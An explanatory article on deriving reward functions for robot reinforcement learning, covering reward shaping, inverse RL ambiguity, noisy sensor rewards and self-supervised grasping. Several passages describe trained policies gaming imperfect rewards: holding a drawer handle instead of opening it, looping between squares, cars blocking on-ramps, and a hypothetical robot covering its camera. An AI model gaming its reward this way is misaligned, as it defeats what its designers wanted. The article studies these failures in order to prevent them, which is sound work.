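# How robots can learn reward functions without human feedback

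## What a reward function is and why every robot skill needs one

A reward function is a rule that assigns a numerical score to what a robot does. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the robot attempts a task many times while an algorithm adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. The score is the algorithm's only measure of success, so a robot that learned to open drawers with one reward function needs a different one to learn to screw in a lightbulb. People have usually supplied these functions by writing formulas, demonstrating the task or judging the robot's attempts. A growing body of research tries to derive them from other sources, such as the robot's own sensors, video, or models trained on text and images.

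### One drawer, 75 decisions

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot arm instructed to "open the middle drawer" of a cabinet, both in simulation and on a physical arm. Each attempt lasts 300 time steps. The robot makes 75 decisions in that time, each setting its next four movements, and it succeeds if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 millimetres open.

The *state* is the situation at a given moment, including the angles of the arm's joints, the position of the gripper, and how far each drawer is open. Cameras and joint sensors usually capture only part of it. An *action* is a movement command. The *policy* maps what the robot senses to what it does, and in practice is a neural network whose parameters change during training. A *rollout*, also called an "episode" or "trajectory", is one recorded attempt from start to end.

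At each decision $t$ the reward function produces a number, $r_t$. The *return* of a rollout is the sum of these numbers, usually with later ones counting for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $T$ is the number of decisions (75 for the drawer), and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the rollouts that the policy produces. We average over rollouts because the scene can start differently each time and the policy may choose its actions partly at random.

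The remaining symbol, $\gamma$, is the *discount*, a number between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example $\gamma$ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The discount therefore makes finishing sooner worth more. With $\gamma$ at 0, only the immediate reward counts. Luo and colleagues set it to 0.999, so a reward of 1 at the last of the 75 decisions is worth about 0.93 at the first, whereas at 0.99 it would be worth less than 0.5.

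In each round of training, the policy produces a batch of rollouts, the reward function scores them, and the algorithm makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected and less likely if they led to less. One training run in the drawer study took 40 rounds of 126 rollouts, or 5,040 attempts. The procedure has no separate check of whether the drawer is open, so if the reward function gives high scores to some other behavior, the robot gets better at that behavior instead.

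### Sparse and dense rewards

The obvious reward for the drawer is 1 at the end of the rollout if the drawer is at least 54 millimetres open, and 0 otherwise. This is a *sparse reward*, one that arrives only when the task is complete. It matches the task exactly, but it can be very hard to learn from. An arm that moves more or less at random will almost never open a drawer, so almost every rollout returns 0 and gives the algorithm no basis for choosing one action over another. A rollout in which the gripper closed on the handle and then slipped scores the same as one in which the arm waved in the air. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), makes the general point that a signal at the end cannot distinguish actions that moved the task forward from those that changed nothing or undid earlier progress.

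How much this hurts training depends on how often the policy succeeds beforehand. In simulation, the drawer policy of Luo and colleagues succeeded in 17.2% of rollouts before reinforcement learning, and training on the simulator's own measure of task completion raised its success rate by 13.9 percentage points. The algorithm can compare such early successes with failures, but it may have none to compare when a policy starts from scratch.

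A *dense reward* pays at many steps, so that partial progress counts. Luo and colleagues also wrote one of these for the drawer. Let $d_t$ be the opening of the middle drawer in millimetres at decision $t$. Then

$$r_t = \Phi(d_{t+1}) - \Phi(d_t), \qquad \Phi(d) = \min\left(\max\left(\tfrac{d}{54},\, 0\right),\, 1\right)$$

The function $\Phi$ is the fraction of the task done, capped at 1. Pulling the drawer from 10 to 20 millimetres earns about 0.19, pushing it back loses the same amount, and opening it past 54 millimetres earns nothing more. Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel and the total reward is the final completion minus the initial completion, so rocking the drawer back and forth gains nothing.

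That cancellation happens because the reward is given for *changes*. Many dense rewards are instead given for being in a promising position, so the robot can keep collecting them by staying there. *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (Zeng, Mu and Shao, 2024) describes this problem in a task where a robot opens a cabinet drawer. When the reward for reaching the handle was high and the reward for pulling was low, the policy settled on staying in contact with the handle, because a clumsy pull tended to break contact and lose the reward. As a made-up example, suppose contact gives a reward of 0.1 per decision and an open drawer gives 1 at the end. Holding the handle for 70 decisions gives 7, so a policy that often slips when it pulls risks losing more reward than it could gain by opening the drawer.

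Murphy describes a partial remedy from 1999. If the extra reward takes the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after an action and $\Phi$ is any function of the state, then adding it to the original reward changes the total only by a constant, so the best policy stays the best. The drawer formula above has nearly this form. But somebody still has to find a $\Phi$ that rises as the task advances, and for a task like folding a shirt, there is no distance to measure progress by, as there is with the drawer.

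Designers therefore face a trade-off. Rewards that are easy to optimise tend to differ from what the designer meant, but rewards that stay true to it can be too sparse to learn from. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) treats this trade-off as the central difficulty of reward design.

### How people supply rewards

Traditionally, an expert writes the reward function as a formula and then tunes it. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. In this process, the designer proposes a reward, trains a policy on it, looks at what the policy does, and revises the reward. Each pass requires a training run. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that the process is jokingly called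 "graduate student descent".

A formula also needs measurements. A simulator can provide the exact distance a drawer has opened. An ordinary kitchen drawer has no sensor, so for a physical robot someone has to add one or build a vision system that estimates the distance.

Sparse formulas are less work, but they too are specific to the skill. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) deliberately keeps reward engineering to a minimum by using the success test for each task as the reward, but its six tasks still need six tests. A bottle has to reach a height of 0.25 metres, a cup or a cube 0.20, and a credit card has to rise 0.18 metres above its starting point. A lightbulb has to turn through more than a full revolution, and a plate has to sit in a rack slot at the desired position and angle. The paper reports no tuning for individual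 tasks, yet the reward for success is 50 for the plate and 10 for the other tasks, and the plate task has an additional term for returning the arm to its home position.

Instead of writing a reward function, a person can show the robot the task, often by steering its arm through it. These demonstrations can train a policy directly, by imitation, with no reward function. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead uses them to infer a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour scores best. A robust reward needs examples from the many situations the robot may encounter, which is why Zeng and colleagues call gathering expert demonstrations "exceedingly costly". Demonstrations of opening a drawer also provide very little information about handling lightbulbs, so the next skill needs new ones.

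People can also let the robot make its own attempts, called rollouts, and judge the results. They may mark each rollout as a success or a failure, or rate its progress on a scale. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5, partly because people apply it more consistently than a continuous score. People may also compare two rollouts and say only which is better, which is called a *preference*. A reward model, a network that predicts reward, can learn from these preferences by giving the preferred rollouts higher returns. Preferences are easier to provide than perfect demonstrations, since people can compare even two bad attempts.

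A person who spends ten seconds on each rollout would need 14 hours to judge all 5,040 rollouts from one run of the drawer task. A reward model trained on a person's judgements reduces that work by scoring the rollouts that nobody looks at. But if it learned only from judgements about drawers, there is little reason to trust its scores for putting a plate in a rack, so a person has to start judging again for the new task.

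### The bottleneck claim

Given difficulties like these, Zeng and colleagues concluded in 2024 that learning reward functions "remains the bottleneck to equip a robot with a broad repertoire ...". In January 2026, Lee and colleagues described reinforcement learning in the real world as "severely limited by the absence of accurate and informative reward models", with people either labelling episodes by hand or tuning brittle formulas. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) also presents reward design as a persistent difficulty for robots meant to acquire skills on their own.

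Each of these papers goes on to propose a way of producing rewards and uses the claim to motivate that work. None of them measured rewards against other obstacles, so the claim should be treated as a hypothesis, and a fairly demanding one. If rewards are *the* bottleneck, then a better reward should make a large difference with everything else held fixed, and robots with good rewards should learn new skills without much further trouble.

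On a simulated chair-pushing task in the study by Zeng and colleagues, a policy trained on a reward written by experts peaked at 35% success, while one trained on a reward that a language model proposed and helped revise reached 84%.

The evidence for the second claim is weaker. In Luo and colleagues' simulated drawer study, the simulator supplied an exact completion reward, yet after 40 rounds of training the policy succeeded in only about 31% of rollouts. More training might have raised that rate, and one drawer task is too little evidence for a firm conclusion. Still, the result suggests that the starting policy, the amount of practice and the learning algorithm can also limit a skill. Imitation further complicates the claim because it can teach a robot new skills without any reward function.

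### What "without human feedback" can mean

Claims to have removed people from reward design can refer to quite different achievements.

The weakest sense of "without human feedback" is that a program or a model, rather than a person, scores each rollout once training starts. This is useful given the 14 hours above. But an expert's handwritten formula, such as the 54-millimetre rule, already scores rollouts without anyone watching the robot.

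In a stronger version, the only human work for each task is stating it. Someone types "open the middle drawer", later types "put the plate in the rack", and gets a usable reward both times without writing a success test, recording a demonstration or labelling anything. This version bears most directly on the bottleneck claim because it removes the work of creating a reward by hand for each new skill.

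The strongest is that no human data enters at any point, including in the training of whatever model produces the reward.

Papers do not always make clear which of these they mean. Zeng and colleagues describe their method as learning rewards "in the absence of humans", and a language model ranks the robot's attempts instead of a person. But the method also uses the success rate in the simulator to decide when to stop and when to adjust the reward further. Somebody had to write a test for each task to measure that rate, so the method still requires some human work.

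The survey by Zhang and colleagues sorts the data used for progress rewards into human-driven, human-in-the-loop and fully automated categories. "Fully automated" means that people do not annotate individual examples. The most common source in that category is the order of frames in successful demonstrations, on the assumption that later frames are closer to completion. Many of those demonstrations are recordings of people doing the task or steering a robot through it.

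Some systems need less human input. In RDA, one of the methods that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares, a model writes the reward as code, and a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, rates how far the resulting policy completed the task. RDA doesn't use the benchmark's success score, so a new task needs little more than a description and information about the environment. But its models learned from text and images that people produced, as did the models in every other method built on a language model or a vision-language model. Most methods described as "without human feedback" therefore meet only the first or the second standard. A robot that sets its own goals and scores them with its own sensors comes closest to the third, though a person still chose the sensors and the rule for picking goals.

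## Why reward functions for robots are hard to get right

A program or model that scores a robot's behavior in place of a person faces the same difficulties the person did. Some are mathematical and would remain even with perfect sensors. Others come from cameras, from tasks with several stages, and from training itself, which pushes a policy to exploit errors in the reward function.

### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

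Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations. It is attractive for robots because most people find it easier to open a drawer than to write a reward function for opening one. But Ng and Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that many reward functions fit any given policy, including some that are useless.

A reward of 0 in every state fits any demonstration at all. Every policy then has a return of 0, so they all tie for best, including the demonstrated one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that further demonstrations never rule this answer out. They also describe a more innocent ambiguity. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to every state, changes the units and leaves the best policy alone, so rewards of 1,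 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. (Adding a constant stops being innocent when the robot can end a rollout early, because longer rollouts then collect it more often.)

A theorem by Ng and Russell gives the full set of rewards that fit. Let $R$ list the reward of each state, let $P_\pi$ hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the demonstrated policy, and let $P_a$ hold the same probabilities for a robot that always takes action $a$. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

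$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the expected return from each state under the demonstrated policy. The condition therefore requires that no other action leads, on average, to states with a higher return. These are linear inequalities, and they usually allow a region of possible rewards instead of a single one.

Watching the same person in different surroundings can narrow down which reward functions explain their behavior. Suppose someone reaches around a cup to get to a drawer handle. They may want to avoid the cup, or they may just like approaching from the left. Removing the cup and watching them reach again would distinguish the two explanations. Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can rearrange the environment at will needs only a small number of such experiments to recover the reward, up to its units, but few people can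 rearrange a kitchen that freely.

### Potential shaping and what data can reveal

The extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged, which Murphy describes, comes from Ng, Harada and Russell, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999):

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The function $\Phi$ is the *potential*. Over a rollout with states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel even with discounting:

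$$F(s_0, s_1) + \gamma F(s_1, s_2) + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1} F(s_{T-1}, s_T) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If $\Phi$ is 0 in every state that ends a rollout, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the robot's behaviour doesn't affect where it starts. The 1999 paper also proves that any other kind of added reward, apart from a change of units, can change the best policy in some environment.

This gives designers some freedom, but it makes rewards harder to infer. A reward given only when the drawer is open can have the same best policies as a shaped reward that also gives credit for each millimetre the drawer opens. When they do, optimal demonstrations do not show which one the demonstrator had in mind.

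Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity is left when the data are unlimited. The answer depends on the kind of data:

| Unlimited data of this kind | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| The optimal policy | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal in every state |
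| A policy that usually, but not always, picks the better action | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action |
| Noisy comparisons of complete rollouts | Potential shaping with equal $\Phi$ at all starting states, and rewards for situations the robot cannot reach |
| Noisy comparisons of any fragments of rollouts | Only rewards for impossible events |

A judge who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does. The noisy judge in this analysis errs more often when two rollouts are close in value, so the error rate shows how far apart they are. A perfect judge reveals only their order. Knowing that a fully open drawer is better than a half-open one, and that both are better than a broken one, does not tell a robot whether to risk breaking the drawer to get it fully open. The noisy judge has this advantage only if its mistakes follow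 the assumed formula exactly, and real people's mistakes may not.

Most of this ambiguity does no harm if the robot will work in the environment where the data came from, since the remaining candidates agree on the best policy there. Skalse and colleagues proved that it can do a lot of harm in other environments. For example, a sticky drawer might open on half of all pulls. One reward function gives 1 when the drawer opens and 0 when it sticks, and another does the reverse. Both average 0.5 per pull, so if waiting earns 0.3, the best policy under either is to pull. If someone then oils the runners and the drawer opens on 90% of pulls, the average rises to 0.9 under the first function but falls to 0.1 under the second, and a robot using the second stops pulling. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that a reward function inferred from behaviour in one environment can assign essentially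 any average reward to an action whose effects are different in the new environment. Moving from a simulator to a physical robot changes the effects of actions in this way.

Later work has reduced the problem but not eliminated it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) resolved the ambiguity for policies that deliberately keep some randomness, and combining several environments reduces it further. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proved that the squared error in the weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This error measure largely ignores differences that the demonstrations barely reveal, so the result does not guarantee that enough demonstrations will fully determine the reward.

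All these results assume a known rule connecting what people want to what they do. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider this assumption practically impossible to satisfy. For example, most algorithms assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but much behavioural research suggests that they don't.

### The same terms with different numbers

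Even someone who knows which events to reward still has to choose the amounts. Take the robot from the previous section that held on to the handle instead of opening the drawer. Suppose a rollout lasts at most 200 steps, the discount is 0.99, and the robot earns 1 for every step in which it touches the handle. Holding on until the end earns

$$\sum_{t=0}^{199} 0.99^t = \frac{1 - 0.99^{200}}{0.01} \approx 86.6$$

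Alternatively, the robot can touch the handle for 50 steps and then open the drawer, which ends the rollout and gives a bonus $B$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{49} 0.99^t + 0.99^{50} B \approx 39.5 + 0.605\,B$$

With a bonus of 50, opening the drawer earns a total of about 69.75, which is less than the robot earns by holding the handle and never opening it. Raising the bonus to 100 brings the total to 100 and makes opening the drawer the best policy. The best policy changes at a bonus of about 77.9, which is the value of the 150 steps of handle-holding that the robot gives up by opening the drawer.

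The right bonus also depends on the discount factor and the robot's skill. With a discount factor of 0.999, the value in Luo and colleagues' drawer study, holding earns about 181 and opening with a bonus of 100 earns about 144, so the robot goes back to holding. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same bonus, if a failed pull makes the robot lose its grip for the rest of the rollout, pulling is worthwhile only when it succeeds at least 78% of the time. A beginner that succeeds on half its pulls does better by holding on, so it never gets the practice it needs to reach that rate.

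*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns more generally that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer rollouts and delay the end of the task. Potential shaping avoids this problem here. Let $\Phi$ be 1 while the gripper touches the handle and 0 otherwise, including once the drawer is open, and start the rollout just before contact. Holding on for all 200 steps then adds only $0.99^{200}$, or 0.13, in total. Opening the drawer at step 50 adds nothing through shaping, but even a bonus of 1 for opening it is worth 0.61 after discounting.

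No reward for progress can pay nothing around every loop unless it has a form like this. *ViStep-RL* (2026), a paper on agents that work from images, proves it for undiscounted rewards in a few lines. Let $F(x, y)$ be the reward for moving from progress $x$ to progress $y$. If staying at 0 must earn nothing, then $F(0,0) = 0$. If going from 0 to $x$ and back must earn nothing, then $F(x,0) = -F(0,x)$. Applying the same requirement to the loop from 0 to $x$ to $y$ and back to 0 gives

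$$F(x,y) = F(0,y) - F(0,x)$$

The reward is therefore a difference between two values of a single function.

An agent that is rewarded for forward steps but not penalized for backward ones can collect reward by moving back and forth. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this kind of reward on simulated agents that had to find their way across small grids. They calculated that an agent shuttling between two neighbouring squares can collect a discounted return of about 2.0, comparable to what it gets for reaching the goal. None of their 20 runs with this bonus learned the task. Similar mistakes occur in physical tasks. *Into My Arms* (2026) trains a robot to carry and place objects. When the robot was rewarded for placement accuracy at every step, it rushed to the goal and placed things imprecisely, because arriving early meant more steps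 of reward. The designers switched to rewarding the change in progress.

Shaping of the correct form can still go wrong during training, because the guarantee covers only which policy is best, not how quickly, or whether, an algorithm finds it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this on a grid where a line of lava with one gap separates the agent from its goal. A potential based on the shortest open path sped up learning. One based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit over the sparse reward and more than doubled deaths in lava early in training.

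Shaping can make lava attractive at first, according to their analysis. The straight-line potential is −1 at the start and 0 at the goal, and it has to be 0 in lava too, because lava ends the episode. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava therefore earns about 0.5 immediately, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over the whole episode, the shaping rewards for dying and for arriving add up to the same amount, so dying is never the best policy. An untrained agent has not yet learned that. On another grid, some agents with the shortest-path potential and a narrow field of view got stuck in loops and never learned.

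### Cameras in place of coordinates

These formulas need the exact measurements that a simulator provides. Zhang and colleagues note that on a physical robot, those measurements are usually noisy or incomplete, if they are available at all.

Noisy measurements can cause a reward function to reward failures, even when a single reading rarely gives the wrong result. Suppose a vision system measures the drawer from the earlier example, which counts as open at 54 millimetres, with a typical error (one standard deviation) of 5 millimetres. If the drawer is stuck at 44 millimetres, a single reading passes the test only 2.3% of the time. But if the system checks after each of the 75 decisions in a rollout and the errors are independent, at least one reading passes in about 82% of rollouts. A success test that ends the rollout at the first passing reading would therefore reward most of these failures.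 Averaging several readings reduces independent errors, but it doesn't correct for a shadow that makes the drawer look 10 millimetres further open in every frame.

Rewarding the change in the drawer's opening also causes problems, because the difference between two independent readings has a typical error of about 7 millimetres. If the drawer moves 2 millimetres between decisions, many good pulls look like pushes. Most of these errors cancel over the whole rollout, but the algorithm still has to learn from a much noisier signal.

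A reward based on how closely camera images match a picture of success doesn't require measuring the drawer, but the images can match for the wrong reasons. *Dejavu* (2025) warns that a robot could find a pose that looks right and stay there, "vibrating in place", without advancing the task. Images also hardly show some things that matter. Zhang and colleagues mention slight misalignments and unstable grasps, and suggest adding force and touch sensors. In a simulator, the reward can also miss things that matter, because it can use only the quantities that the simulator's designers chose to represent.

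### One image, several stages

A clear camera image can also fail to show what has already happened. If a robot has to put two spoonfuls of sugar into a cup of coffee, the cup looks much the same after one spoonful as after two. A reward that depends only on the current image must score both equally, so the robot gets no credit for adding the second spoonful and no penalty for adding a third.

Zhang and colleagues describe a robot that picks up several objects in turn, with the first and second picks looking nearly identical. Suppose the robot moves four blocks into a closed box, and each new block appears in the same place. When it reaches for a block, the task is 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% complete, but the image is the same every time. If all four stages are equally common in the training data, the single estimate with the lowest squared error is 37.5%, which is 37.5 percentage points too high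 for the first block and 37.5 too low for the last.

Mathematically, this is easy to fix by including the number of finished blocks in the state. A simulator can keep that count, but a physical robot's software has to infer it from earlier video frames and detect if a block falls out again. Longer video contains more of the evidence but takes longer to process, which is a problem if the robot needs a reward while it is still working. Some progress models therefore keep an explicit memory of what the robot has done.

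### Optimisation and the errors in a reward

All of these difficulties leave errors in the reward function. Training searches for high scores, so it tends to find the places where the score is too high.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often training on an imperfect reward backfires. They generated many small artificial environments, gave each a true reward and a series of imperfect substitutes, and trained policies on the substitutes with increasing intensity. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose at first and then fell as training intensified. The environments were abstract and the rewards randomly generated, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens with robots, but the result shows that the effect can occur in environments that weren't designed to produce it.

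Their explanation represents each policy geometrically, as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. The policy's return is the sum of these coordinates weighted by the rewards, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Training moves the point in the direction that raises the imperfect reward fastest. While the point is inside the solid, this also raises the true reward, provided that the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the point hits a face, it has to move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. In their experiments, stopping early enough prevented every such fall but lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

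Another weakness of learned rewards is that their accuracy is measured on the data they learned from. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) proves that low training error does not guarantee that the trained policy has low *regret*, the gap between its true return and the best possible one. The guarantee fails when the situations that some high-regret policy visits make up less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training data.

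Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward model is exactly right everywhere except in those situations, where it always outputs 1. Its average error is below $\varepsilon$, but the bad policy earns 1 at every step under this model, so no other policy can score higher.

Suppose the gripper blocks the camera in one of every 1,000 training images, and the model wrongly outputs 1 for those images. If it is right about all the others, its average error is at most 0.001, which looks excellent on any test set drawn from the same data. But a robot can get a perfect score without opening the drawer by holding its gripper in front of the camera for the whole rollout.

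Low error does guarantee low regret if the data cover every combination of situation and action well enough. If each combination makes up at least a fraction $p$ of the data and the average error is $\varepsilon$, then the error for any one of them is at most $\varepsilon/p$, and the regret is at most $2\varepsilon/(p(1-\gamma))$. With a million combinations, $p$ is at most one in a million. Guaranteeing a regret of at most a tenth of the largest possible return, $1/(1-\gamma)$, would require an average error below 0.00000005. A robot with a camera faces far more than a million combinations, so this guarantee has little practical use there.

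Another approach keeps the policy close to behaviour for which the reward is known to be reasonable. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider a substitute reward that correlates with the true reward under a starting policy. In one simulation, self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, and average speed is used as a substitute for short commutes. The two rewards correlate under normal driving. But cars trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely, and the true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380.

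Laidlaw and colleagues then proved a lower limit on how much the true reward improves. Let $\Delta$ be the improvement in the true return over the starting policy and $\tilde\Delta$ the improvement in the substitute, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the starting policy. For any policy that does only things the starting policy also sometimes does,

$$\Delta \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

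Here $\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the old policy's. It is 0 if nothing has changed, and it grows quickly when the new policy spends more time in situations that used to be rare. With a correlation of 0.9 and a $\chi^2$ of 4, the substitute has to improve by 0.87 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any real improvement. For a robot that moves entirely into situations that made up 0.1% of its earlier behaviour, like the one blocking its camera, $\chi^2$ is at least 999 and the threshold rises to 13.8 standard deviations. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a limit with a similar structure for language models, in which a reward model's training error is weighted more heavily as the policy moves away from the training data.

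Laidlaw and colleagues applied this result by penalising large departures from the starting policy, which kept the true reward above that policy's in all five of their environments. The penalty suits a robot that can already open the drawer on some attempts and needs to become more reliable. It helps much less if the robot has never opened a drawer, because success would be a large departure from anything it has done.

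## Rewards from the robot's own sensors and self-chosen goals

A robot can detect some physical events with its own sensors. For example, a two-fingered gripper closes completely when it is empty, but an object such as a stapler keeps the fingers apart, and the gripper's position reading shows the gap. A reward based on that reading requires no demonstrations or human observer.

### Grasps that the robot checks itself

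In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) trained robot arms at Google this way to pick objects out of a bin. A grasp counted as a success if the gripper reading was above 1 centimetre. That test often missed thin objects, so the robot also photographed the bin before and after dropping whatever it was holding. If the two pictures differed, it had been holding something.

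Between 6 and 14 arms made about 800,000 attempts over two months. People only switched the system on and changed the objects in the bins. Random movements succeeded in 10% to 30% of early attempts, which gave the network some successes to learn from. In a test of 100 attempts on new objects, the trained system failed 20% of the time, compared with 35% for a hand-designed system and 69% for random movements.

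Two years later, *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) applied reinforcement learning to the same task. Seven arms made 580,000 attempts in about 800 robot hours, with a reward of 1 if the picture test detected an object and 0 if it didn't. After another 28,000 attempts with the improving policy, the robots grasped objects they hadn't seen in training 96% of the time. They had also learned to prepare for some grasps without a separate reward for doing so, such as by knocking over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to pick up.

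Kalashnikov and colleagues examined 28 attempts by their best policy that the picture test had marked as failures and found that 3 had succeeded. Missed successes waste some data but give a policy nothing to exploit. A policy could exploit false positives, and checking only the marked failures can't show how common those are.

Even this simple reward needed tuning. The researchers wanted faster grasps, so they subtracted 0.05 from the reward at every step, which raised success from 53% to 63% in one comparison. Lowering the discount from 0.9 to 0.7 for the same purpose cut success to 28%. They also had to write a rough grasping script that succeeded 15% to 30% of the time, because random actions earned a reward too rarely for the robot to learn from them.

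Grasping is unusually well suited to this approach because the gripper's sensors can detect whether it is holding an object, and dropping the object back into the bin sets up the next attempt. Gripper readings can't show whether a plate is in the right slot of a rack, and a drawer must be closed before the robot can practice opening it again. A person also had to design the drop test, which is unsuitable for fragile objects such as lightbulbs. With a sensor check, nobody has to judge rollouts, but each new skill may need another check.

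### Learning from a push that missed

One way around this is to use the same reward rule for many tasks. In *goal-reaching*, the policy receives a goal as an extra input, and the reward depends only on whether the robot has reached it. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, trained a simulated arm to push a box to any chosen position on a table, using the reward

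$$r(s', g) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \lVert x(s') - g \rVert \le \epsilon \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the state after an action, $x(s')$ is the position of the box in that state, $g$ is the goal position and $\epsilon$ is a fixed tolerance. The reward is sparse, so an untrained arm gets −1 at every step of almost every rollout.

Hindsight experience replay makes these failures useful by changing the goal afterwards. Suppose a rollout lasts 50 steps and the goal is to push a box 20 centimetres to the right. The arm clips the box, which slides 12 centimetres to the left and stops at step 30. Under the original goal, the robot earns −1 at all 50 steps, for a total of −50. The algorithm stores this rollout along with a copy in which the goal is the box's final position. The copy records a successful push to the left, so the robot earns −1 for 29 steps and 0 from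 then on, for a total of −29.

The second copy is accurate because the goal affects what the robot chooses to do but not how the box slides. The learning algorithm must be *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. Because the policy takes the goal as an input, what it learns about one position carries over to nearby positions, and eventually to the ones it kept missing.

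The paper also tests relabelling on a toy problem in which the state is a row of bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a particular pattern. A standard algorithm could solve the problem with up to 13 bits. With relabelling, it solved the problem with up to 50 bits, which allow about $10^{15}$ patterns.

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the arm on pushing a box, sliding a puck to a target beyond its reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The algorithm solved all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. They also tried replacing the sparse reward with various rewards based on the distance between the object and the goal, but training then failed on every task, even with relabelling. Some policies learned not to touch the box at all, probably because pushing it in the wrong direction reduced their reward.

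Relabelling can only turn a failure into a success at a goal the robot actually reached, so an arm that never lifts the box collects many successes on the table but none in the air. Andrychowicz and colleagues got around this by starting half of the lifting rollouts with the box already in the gripper. When *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) tested hindsight replay without those starts, it always failed on the task. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that they could also leave out those starts if they put some of the goals on the table, but that still requires a person to make the practice easier.

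They also tried the lifting policy on a physical arm, using a separate network to estimate the box's position from camera images. The policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. After they retrained it with errors of about 1 centimetre added to its measurements, it succeeded in all 5.

One formula therefore covers every position of the box, so nobody has to write a separate reward for each. But a person still chose to define goals by the box's position, and goals defined that way can't describe an open drawer or a folded shirt.

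### Why pixels are a poor measure of distance

A camera image can express those goals. The robot could save an image from its earlier experience, set it as a goal, and earn more reward the closer its current view comes to that image. The simplest way to measure the distance between the two images is to subtract one from the other, square the difference at each pixel, add up the squares and take the square root.

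Suppose a small block covers 16 pixels of the image and differs from the background by 1 unit of brightness. If only the block is in the wrong place, the current image differs from the goal image at the 16 pixels where the block is and the 16 where it should be, so the distance between the images is $\sqrt{32}$, or about 5.7. The distance is the same whether the block is right beside its target or at the far end of the table, so pushing it closer doesn't increase the reward until the two positions overlap.

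If the arm is also in the wrong place, another 800 pixels are wrong and the distance rises to 28.8. A robot can cut this by 80% by copying the arm's pose from the goal image and ignoring the block. Dimming the whole image by 0.1 produces a distance of 6.4, more than the misplaced block alone.

A better measure is *temporal distance*, the smallest number of steps in which the robot could get from one state to the other. It doesn't depend on how many pixels an object covers, but the robot can't measure it directly from an image and has to learn it from experience. *Contrastive reinforcement learning*, a related approach, trains networks to measure how well an action in the current state matches a goal, and uses that similarity as the action's estimated value. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports strong results for this approach on robot tasks without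 hand-designed rewards, but says the amount of experience needed is now the main bottleneck. If so, removing the reward formula has revealed a different obstacle from the one Zeng and colleagues named.

### Skills that a second network can recognise

A robot that learns by reaching goals still needs a way to choose which goals to practise. *Unsupervised skill discovery* avoids this choice by having the robot learn a set of behaviours that differ from each other. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) tested a well-known version, DIAYN, on simulated robots.

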